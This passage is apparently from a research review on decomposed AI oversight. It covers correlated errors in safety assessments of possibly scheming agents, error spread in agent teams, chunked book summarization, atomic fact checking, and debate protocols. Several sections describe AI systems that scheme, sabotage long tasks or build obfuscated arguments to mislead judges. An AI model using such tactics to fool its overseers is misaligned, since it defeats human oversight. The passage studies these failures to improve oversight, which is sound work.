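| | Tasks resembled ordinary use? | Developer ran tests as described? | Trust the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
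| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two procedures a court can follow. In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each condition and derive the conclusion from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the conclusion.

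Whether it is better to vote on the conditions or on the conclusion depends on which mistake the regulator most wants to avoid. Suppose each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of judging each condition correctly. If both conditions hold, the reviewers correctly accept the figure 80% of the time by voting on the conditions and 70% of the time by voting on the conclusion. If exactly one condition fails, they wrongly accept it 9% of the time by voting on the conditions and 7% of the time by voting on the conclusion. A regulator who worries more about false assurance than about delay might therefore prefer a vote on the conclusion. Decomposed oversight can't easily provide one, because someone who has judged only one part hasn't seen enough to judge the whole.

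Accepting each part separately can cause trouble even when there is only one judge. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good reason to believe every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some are surely wrong. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true. If a safety report makes 300 claims and each is 99% likely to be true, a judge may reasonably accept any one of them. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is only 5%, and about three are probably false. This is a serious problem if the conclusion needs every claim, though it matters little if the false ones are incidental.

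A weakest-step rule, like the one Ought used for film reviews, hides this problem because it scores an argument by its least likely step. It would give the 300 claims together a score of 99%, while multiplying their probabilities gives 5%. For a shorter argument with four necessary steps that are 90%, 85%, 80% and 80% likely to be right, the weakest-step rule gives 80% and multiplication gives 49%.

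Either answer may be correct. The figure is 80% if the steps fail together as often as possible, and 49% if they fail independently. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 35%, because the chances of failure add up to 65%. Even when all four scores are accurate, then, the strength of the argument could be between 35% and 80%. How often the steps fail together is a property of the whole argument, like simplicity in Fodor's account of the Quinean property, so nobody can determine it by judging one step alone.

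### Ten papers that share an assumption

When a conclusion needs every step to be right and the steps tend to fail together, the chance that the whole argument holds is higher than the product of the steps' individual chances. When several studies each support the same conclusion, shared failures weaken their combined support, because a mistake in one study is less likely to be offset by another study that got it right.

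Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply this point to a plan for automating safety research. In the plan, each generation of AI agents studies whether the next would be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People or agents then combine the studies into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

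Some studies may contain mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In many fields later experiments would expose such mistakes, but in AI safety research the next evidence might come only after someone had deployed a dangerous system.

An assessment split into parts still requires disputed judgments. One part might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new agent. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues object that current oversight protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part.

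The assessment can also be wrong when every study is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. A reviewer initially considers scheming as likely as not. Each paper would report a reassuring result 90% of the time if the agent were not scheming and 27% of the time if it were. One reassuring paper correctly lowers the probability of scheming from 50% to 23%. If the reviewer treats the ten as independent, each multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.27/0.90, or 0.3, so the final odds are

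$$0.3^{10}\approx 0.000006$$

or about 1 in 170,000.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the tests can't detect scheming, and a scheming agent gets a reassuring result 90% of the time. If it is right, a scheming agent gets one 20% of the time. The average is still 27%, so each paper is exactly as informative as before. The odds of scheming after all ten are now

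$$0.1\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.9}\right)^{10}+0.9\times\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^{10}\approx 0.1$$

which is a probability of about 9%. The reviewer who assumed independence underestimated the risk by a factor of about 15,000. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change the result, but an equally informative one that didn't depend on the theory would lower the probability to about 3%.

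Research agents may share assumptions because they have the same training, human reviewers because they have the same biases, and whole fields because they use the same methods. The links between their errors can also change suddenly. If the new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would be wrong at once.

Bowkis and colleagues add that flaws in a group of papers can be statistically dependent even if the flaws in any two of them are independent. For example, three studies might each have an even chance of being flawed, with four equally likely outcomes: only the first is flawed, only the second, only the third, or all three. Learning whether one study is flawed doesn't change the odds for each of the others. Yet all three are flawed 25% of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026)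 makes the same point about AI models, where correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together.

Current protocols mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the parts are easy to combine. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion must be true if every step is. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability instead, and combining the probabilities requires knowing how they depend on one another. A newer form of debate assigns probabilities to the parts, but it requires stability, meaning that the conclusion must still hold after small changes in those probabilities.

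An agent could select a few key papers to give the reviewer fewer connections to consider, but the reviewer would then have to trust the selection. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. In the example, the reviewer would add the shared theory to the diagram, with its 10% chance of being wrong, and get the right answer. This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed, and finding the others is the relevance problem again.

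Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have less to check. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much they had preserved. But because this score measures agreement with the original conclusions, the new studies could score well while preserving a mistake that all the old ones shared.

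The other proposals are mostly experiments. Researchers could test whether agents can predict sets of connected events. They could try new protocols on non-experts, using questions that non-experts find hard but specialists find easy, so that specialists can check the answers. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tried to find them. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often real safety studies share a hidden assumption, but the results on AI judges make it unsafe to assume that research by similar agents is independent.

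### Errors among cooperating agents

When AI agents work in teams, one agent's mistake can become another's input. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same total computation. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but teams whose members worked separately did 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks in the game Minecraft.

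The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could study company filings while another followed the news, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. Minecraft tasks, such as crafting a wall, didn't divide this way. One agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent. The messages between agents used up computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

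Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked without communicating and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Teams whose members didn't communicate failed 63% of their tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, or about 1.2 times as often. After accounting for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found that this measure of error growth did not significantly predict performance.

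A coordinator did reduce one kind of error that matters for decomposed oversight. In 24% of cases, agents working separately failed to use something already established, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator. Someone who reads all the findings has a chance to connect the footnote with the sabotage figure.

The effect of an error also depends on how many agents receive it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted false information in teams that answered questions by combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the error. A safety review could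 be similarly vulnerable if every judge worked from the same mistaken summary.

More capable agents may also be less likely to correct one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. The paper suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, so other models are more likely to defer to them.

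Yu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a team's behaviour from its parts. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these measurements according to which agents passed messages to which. Their predictions of how strongly errors would affect each setup had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured effects. A method that went straight from the planted error to the final answer, without following the messages between agents, reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

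Separate measurements of the agents largely predicted which teams were most vulnerable, which is evidence against a strong form of holism. But the researchers also needed to know how the agents were connected. They knew what error they had planted and where, whereas a safety reviewer has to find errors nobody has pointed out.

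## Long texts summarised and checked in pieces

The largest early test of decomposed oversight used whole novels. A person needs about twelve hours to read one and another hour to summarise it, so collecting human judgments of complete summaries is slow. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the work so that people could train a model without reading the books. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had helped propose iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, managed the team at OpenAI.

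### Summaries of summaries

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Two more rounds usually left a single summary of the whole book. At every level, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, for context on the story so far.

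People gave feedback at each level. At first they wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared two of the model's summaries and chose the better one, and these choices determined the reward for reinforcement learning. Comparing two summaries of a passage took about two minutes. At higher levels, people read only the summaries from the level below and judged the new summary against those, so a summary that repeated a mistake from a passage summary counted as accurate.

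The main model was the largest version of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Wu and colleagues tested it on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in its training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. The readers' summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average.

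Feedback on the parts had therefore taught the model to write some good summaries of whole books. But its whole-book summaries scored well below its summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from one level to the next. Feedback from higher levels didn't help, since a model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary above them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. One possible reason is that the summaries people worked from got worse at higher levels. When these were less coherent, people agreed less often about which new summary was better.

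### What the summaries lost

The book summaries often read like lists of events, and some contained mistakes that a little more context would have prevented. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Quotations misled Ought's judges in a similar way.

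Other losses are harder to prevent. A detail in a detective story may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and by then the model has left it out. A character's growing resentment may show only in hints, each too minor for a chapter summary. The readers' most common complaint was that the model confused the characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, a character named Mo dies in the crash instead, but later attends a wedding.

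A small side test suggests that the model lost so much partly because it had no guidance on what to keep. Wu and colleagues gave the model a question at every step and told it to answer or, if it couldn't, to summarise anything relevant. The final text contained a correct answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But each question had to be thought of in advance and required another pass through the whole book.

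GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book at once, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the faults came from splitting the books and how many from a weak model. The type of text also seems to matter. Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and all six were among the eleven with the highest-rated summaries. This is mildly encouraging for safety reports, which are also non-fiction and don't rely on a plot.

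Wu and colleagues also describe a better version of the procedure, in which people at higher levels would use the summaries as an aid but could consult the original text when something looked confusing. They didn't try it, partly because of GPT-3's short context. This version would have let people catch some of the inherited mistakes, although they would have had no reason to check a false summary that read smoothly.

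### Merging summaries or updating one

An alternative is to read the book in order and revise one running summary after each passage. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared this with summarising passages separately and merging the summaries level by level. A holist would expect the running summary to be more coherent, since it always includes the story so far.

GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books in both ways. Four readers who saw only the summaries marked everything they found confusing. They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The table gives the number of problems per 100 sentences.

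| Problem | Running summary | Merged summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, object or place | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Unexplained event | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or viewpoint | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Chang and colleagues suggest that updating is harder than merging because the model has to decide at each step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the rest. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, so a model that reads 2,048 at a time has to do this about 93 times. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, could read 88,000 at a time and needed about three steps. With the longer passages, the share of sentences without a problem in its running summaries rose from 78.6% to 90.9%, about the same as for merging. GPT-4 identified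 the problems. Human reviewers agreed with 78% of its complaints, compared with 80% of those made by human readers.

The readers slightly preferred the merged summaries overall, by 54% to 44%, but 83% of their judgments favoured the running summaries for detail. Neither result shows which method is more accurate, because nobody checked the summaries systematically against the books. A summary with an invented plot could get a perfect score if it was easy to follow. Chang and colleagues noticed factual errors with every method. For instance, GPT-4 gave a character the right parents in one part of a summary and the wrong ones in another.

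### When splitting beats reading everything

A model that can fit a whole text into its context may still read it badly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, therefore ask when it is better to have several models take notes on separate pieces and another model merge the notes. They distinguish three sources of error: dependence between the pieces, mistakes that models make more often as their input grows, and faulty merging. For a split task, they write the share of the ideal score that the system achieves as a product:

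$$\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(y^*)}=\frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)}\times\frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))}\times\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(h(a^*))}$$

S is the score and y\* is the right answer. a\* is the best possible set of notes in the chosen format, and â is the set the models actually write. h\* is the best available way of merging the notes, and h is the one the system uses. The fractions on the right measure the share of the score that remains after splitting, imperfect merging and imperfect note-taking, respectively. If they are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the system gets 68% of the ideal score.

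The equation is true by definition, since the middle terms cancel, but it gives the holist's objection a precise form. If the first fraction is low, better judges and better merging cannot make the result good. However, that fraction depends on what the notes may contain. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list split between two models, one with 3, 8 and 20 and the other with 5, 6 and 9. If each reports only its own second-smallest number, the merging model receives 8 and 6 and can't work out that the answer is 5. If each reports its two smallest, the merging model receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find the answer.

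Xu, Zhu and colleagues also give conditions under which splitting is better for every text above some length. They define loss as minus the logarithm of the share achieved, so that losses from different sources add up. The conditions are that the loss from reading everything grows faster than linearly with the text's length, the loss per piece stays below a fixed limit, and the losses from dependence and merging grow at most linearly.

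Suppose a text has T thousand tokens, and the loss is 0.001T² for a single model and 0.02T for the split. At 10,000 tokens, the single model achieves 90% of the ideal score and the split achieves 82%. The two are equal at 20,000 tokens, and at 40,000 the split leads by 45% to 20%. At 200,000 the split is still ahead, but it achieves only 2% of the ideal score. The result guarantees that splitting will be better than using a single model for long enough texts, but it doesn't guarantee that splitting will be good enough to rely on.

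The experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024. The scores measure accuracy, except in the third and fifth rows, where they measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Whole text | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best size of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Find the nth smallest or largest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
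| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a text | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

On the number task, Llama with the split also beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when reading the whole list. The last column slightly overstates how well splitting works, because the best size was chosen using the test results. But the sizes that scored best on three to ten sample texts were usually close to the best overall.

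Splitting the script never helped Llama name the hidden speaker, and small pieces made its answers much less accurate. Clues to who is speaking may come from conversations far apart in the script. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference. Xu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that dependence between the pieces is the main difficulty in this task. That is plausible, but the task was also hard without splitting, since a model that read the whole script was wrong 82% of the time.

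### Whole books in one context

Newer models can read far more text at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest context windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested models on summarising entire books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is close to 600,000 tokens long. Developers no longer need a tree of summaries just to fit a novel into a model.

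A model given a whole book may still use it differently from a human reader. *Attention Flows* (2026) traced each sentence of a summary to the chapters it drew on, and found systematic differences between models and people. A model also doesn't always need the whole text. To answer questions about long articles, a system in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) selected at most 1,500 tokens, about a quarter of a typical article. It answered 81.0% correctly, about the same as when the model read everything, while a simpler way of selecting passages got 70.4%. But the system could tell from each question what to look for.

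A person checking a summary of a novel can't read the whole novel in two minutes, and can't always check the summary one chapter at a time. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of text. It includes errors that can be found only by comparing different chapters.

Tessler and colleagues propose the same kind of tree for public debates. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal is untested and could fail in the same way as the summaries of novels. If one person at each table objects to a plan, every table's statement might leave the objection out, and the final statement would then omit an objection that 100 people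 share.

### Checking a text claim by claim

People can also split a finished text into separate claims and check each against a source. The best-known method comes from Sewon Min and colleagues in *FActScore* (2023). A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A person or another model then looks for support for each statement in a source such as Wikipedia. The score is

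$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

where A_y is the set of atomic facts in text y, C is the source, and the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. A biography with 19 supported facts out of 20 scores 95%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) spells out three assumptions behind the method: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

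The score also treats a text as accurate if each of its facts is accurate. Chiang and Lee (2024) give a counterexample in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked a model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the footballer's year of death, 1970, as if they belonged to one man. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so the biography scores 100%, but no such person existed. A safety report could mislead in the same way if it combined the sabotage rate of one version of a system with the security tests of another.

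Chiang and Lee fixed the score by first grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. The checker then has to find support for the whole group on one person's page. Human annotators applied both the original and the revised method to biographies of people with ambiguous names, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked by person |
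|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Checking the facts separately even ranks two of the models in the wrong order. Llama copied more sentences accurately from its sources, but mixed up the people more often. When language models did the grouping and checking instead of people, Llama's score fell only from 95.3% to 86.4%, about half the drop that people found.

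### True events in a false order

A text can also mislead about a single person by reordering true events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy even though every event happened.

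Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. To make a false version of each, a language model split the summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth story in the new order. The test measures how likely a method is to score a true summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore got 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, which did the checking for FActScore, got 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the whole source. FActScore's splitting had removed nearly all the information that distinguished true summaries from false ones.

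Their repair, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events as well as their truth:

$$\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

Here α is the share of the facts that are events, and S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports. S_EO measures how well the order of events matches the source, and equals 1 minus the share of pairs of true events that are in the wrong order. Suppose the false story about Amy puts the outing first, then the violence, then the break-up. Two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so S_EO is 1/3. If the story contains no descriptions, it scores 0.33, while FActScore would give it 1.0.

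DoveScore got 65.3% on MontageLie, far better than FActScore but only one percentage point better than the same model reading the whole text. On the stories with the fewest events out of place, DoveScore got 57.9% and the model reading the whole text got 58.6%. Checking the order of events therefore recovered the accuracy lost by splitting the text, but neither method was reliable. The model was small and dates from 2024, so current models may do much better with both methods.

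In principle, people can also check the order of events in parts. If an account contains ten events, nine extra checks are enough to confirm their order: whether the first came before the second, the second before the third, and so on. DoveScore instead has a model sort all the events at once, and Zheng and colleagues identify this step as needing more work. Each check is a small question, but whoever answers it may have to find two events that are chapters apart.

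Other relations need their own checks. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true but the "because" is nonsense, and their method doesn't test it. A checker could treat the causal link as another claim. This is harder when the text only implies the link, as in the story about Amy, because someone must first notice what a reader will infer.

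Combining verified facts can also create new errors. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a model turned separate facts back into prose. Of the facts in the result, 93% to 94% were right, whereas perfect splitting and merging would have given 100%. Merging had introduced the error in five of the 20 faulty examples the researchers examined.

Checking for identity, order and cause does not catch omissions. FActScore measures the share of a text's claims that are true, without measuring what the text leaves out, so a writer can raise the score by omitting doubtful claims. A summary of the safety report that gives the sabotage rate but never mentions the excluded tasks contains no false claim. To catch the omission, someone has to start from the report and ask what the summary should have included.

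## Arguments whose parts are chosen by a dishonest system

A careless reviewer may separate a footnote from the figure it affects. An AI system that wants people to accept a false conclusion can do more harm if it chooses the parts, because it can put its error where nobody is likely to find it. Letting the system choose may be hard to avoid, since an AI system that wrote the 300-page safety report may also be the only one able to break it into claims that a person can check. Training then rewards the system for any split that gets the conclusion accepted, true or not. Debate guards against this by rewarding a second AI system for exposing the error.

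### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a dispute about how many primes there are below some limit. Suppose one debater claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many are below 50 and how many are above. These two counts must add up to 26, but the true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of the debater's is wrong. If it says 15 and 11, the opponent picks the upper half, and the first debater has to split that in turn. After about seven splits, it is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime, which the judge can reject because 91 = 7 × 13. For the primes below a billion, the debate would take about 30 splits.

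A debate about a report works in the same way, with the opponent picking the claim it considers weakest at each split.

Irving and colleagues proved that this works for every problem in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with limited memory (at most some fixed power of the length of the question), however long it takes. For any such problem there is a fast judging procedure H for which the answer to question q is yes exactly when

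$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

The first debater has an opening statement x₀ and an answer to any reply the opponent could make, in every round until the judge accepts. Without an opponent, a fast judge who sees one supporting argument can settle only the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class than the one debate can settle.

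The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computation. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half contains the wrong count. An opponent who knew only that the total was wrong would have to guess the half. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is far too many to carry out when n = 200. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach the limit it describes.

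They also ran a small experiment in which the debaters could play well. A judge program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two debating programs, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing the pixels, and could test thousands of continuations on the judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% if any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

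### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems. They chose judges who could follow an argument but not solve the problem. Each judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters at first did well by being evasive or by changing what they meant by a word. Barnes and Christiano responded by requiring debaters to state their claims explicitly and by letting an opponent question a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which dishonest debaters could also use. An obfuscated argument has many plausible steps with a flaw somewhere among them, and neither the judge nor an honest opponent can feasibly find it.

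Suppose an AI system sabotages its users' long tasks, and a dishonest debater has to argue that it doesn't. The debater makes two claims:

1. The system behaves the same way in long tasks as in short ones.
2. If it does, its clean record in short tests shows that it doesn't sabotage long tasks.

Suppose a dishonest system argues that it doesn't sabotage long tasks because tests show it doesn't sabotage short ones, and it behaves the same way in both. Both premises sound reasonable, but if the system does sabotage long tasks, one must be false. Either it behaves differently in long tasks, or it also sabotages short ones and the tests missed it. An honest debater may be sure of the sabotage, perhaps after years of working with such systems, without knowing which premise is false.

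The dishonest debater can then support each claim with two more, built around another fact that neither side knows. Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic that a debater can repeat this indefinitely, with exactly one false claim in the latest round and each claim in that round equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checked ten of them at random would find the false one about 1% of the time.

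Another of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't find its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The honest debater would have to find a factor to show which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that nobody would expect to find a factor even if one existed.

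The dishonest physics arguments had no such giveaway, because the honest ones were also long and depended on every step. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of each was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest debater could also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whichever debater was honest, the judge would see a long argument that one debater trusted and the other didn't.

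Barnes and Christiano attribute the honest debater's difficulty to how experts know things. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly through concepts and intuitions from experience, while the argument before the judge is structured quite differently. Being sure that the conclusion is wrong then gives the expert little help in finding the wrong step. This resembles Dreyfus's account of expertise, but the difficulty doesn't come from holism, because each step is true or false by itself and someone with enough time could check them all.

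The researchers published sample arguments but no win rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates therefore show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often they would succeed.

It may not be possible to solve this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument and checking every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own version is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are small enough to check or that are wrong only if many steps are wrong.

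### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the first version, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025.

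1. The estimator says how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator has made it too likely or too unlikely.
5. The prover splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

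In each round the prover receives

$$\frac{a\,(v-p)}{\rho^{k}}$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and a is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To get v, the protocol draws truth values for the subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities, and sets v to 1 if they make the current claim true and 0 if not. In the last round, v is the human verdict. The number of rounds still to come is k, so later rounds count for more, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive an argument may be.

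For example, suppose the estimator gave a claim a 30% probability, the prover called this too low, and the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims imply 80% for the claim. The prover then gains 0.5/ρᵏ on average. If the estimator is consistent, the prover gains nothing on average until a person's verdict shows that the estimator was wrong.

Making the prover bet against the estimator's probabilities removes most of the incentive to obfuscate. Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give the main claim 0% and each subclaim 90%. These estimates are consistent because exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The prover has to bet against one of the 90% estimates. If it bets that the estimate is too low and a person then judges that subclaim, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the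 time, for an average of zero.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with an answer drawn from the estimator's first probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the total, where d is the depth of the tree:

- **Completeness:** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its splits are stable, it can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does.
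- **Soundness:** Whatever the prover does, some estimator can hold its average to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η (eta).

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover that meets these conditions earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that gives wrong answers to a fifth of the questions earns at most 0.0031 plus η. Training would favour the honest prover if η is less than the difference, about 0.0008.

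These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the prover may still get away with a lie on a particular one. The estimator must also adapt to each new version of the prover. In the proof, the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also needs the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it.

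### Stable and unstable arguments

Stability is the requirement that a conclusion survive small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true value,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, the prover might say that 66 of them support the claim, or only 50.

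| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to change the majority | ρ | Chance that one random check exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |

If each paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 3.9% chance of changing in the first case and up to a 50% chance in the second.

An honest prover needs stability because an estimator can be dishonest too. Suppose 50 papers support the claim. The estimator can say that one is wrong but that it doesn't know which, and give each a 98% chance of being right. This changes the conclusion from true to false, yet the estimate for each paper is off by only two percentage points, so the prover gains little by exposing the error. With 66 papers, the estimator would have to give at least one sound paper no more than about 74%, which is a much larger error.

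Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent first checks whether the prover's split is too sensitive, and if it is, the prover loses. To check, the opponent gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the stable example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9.

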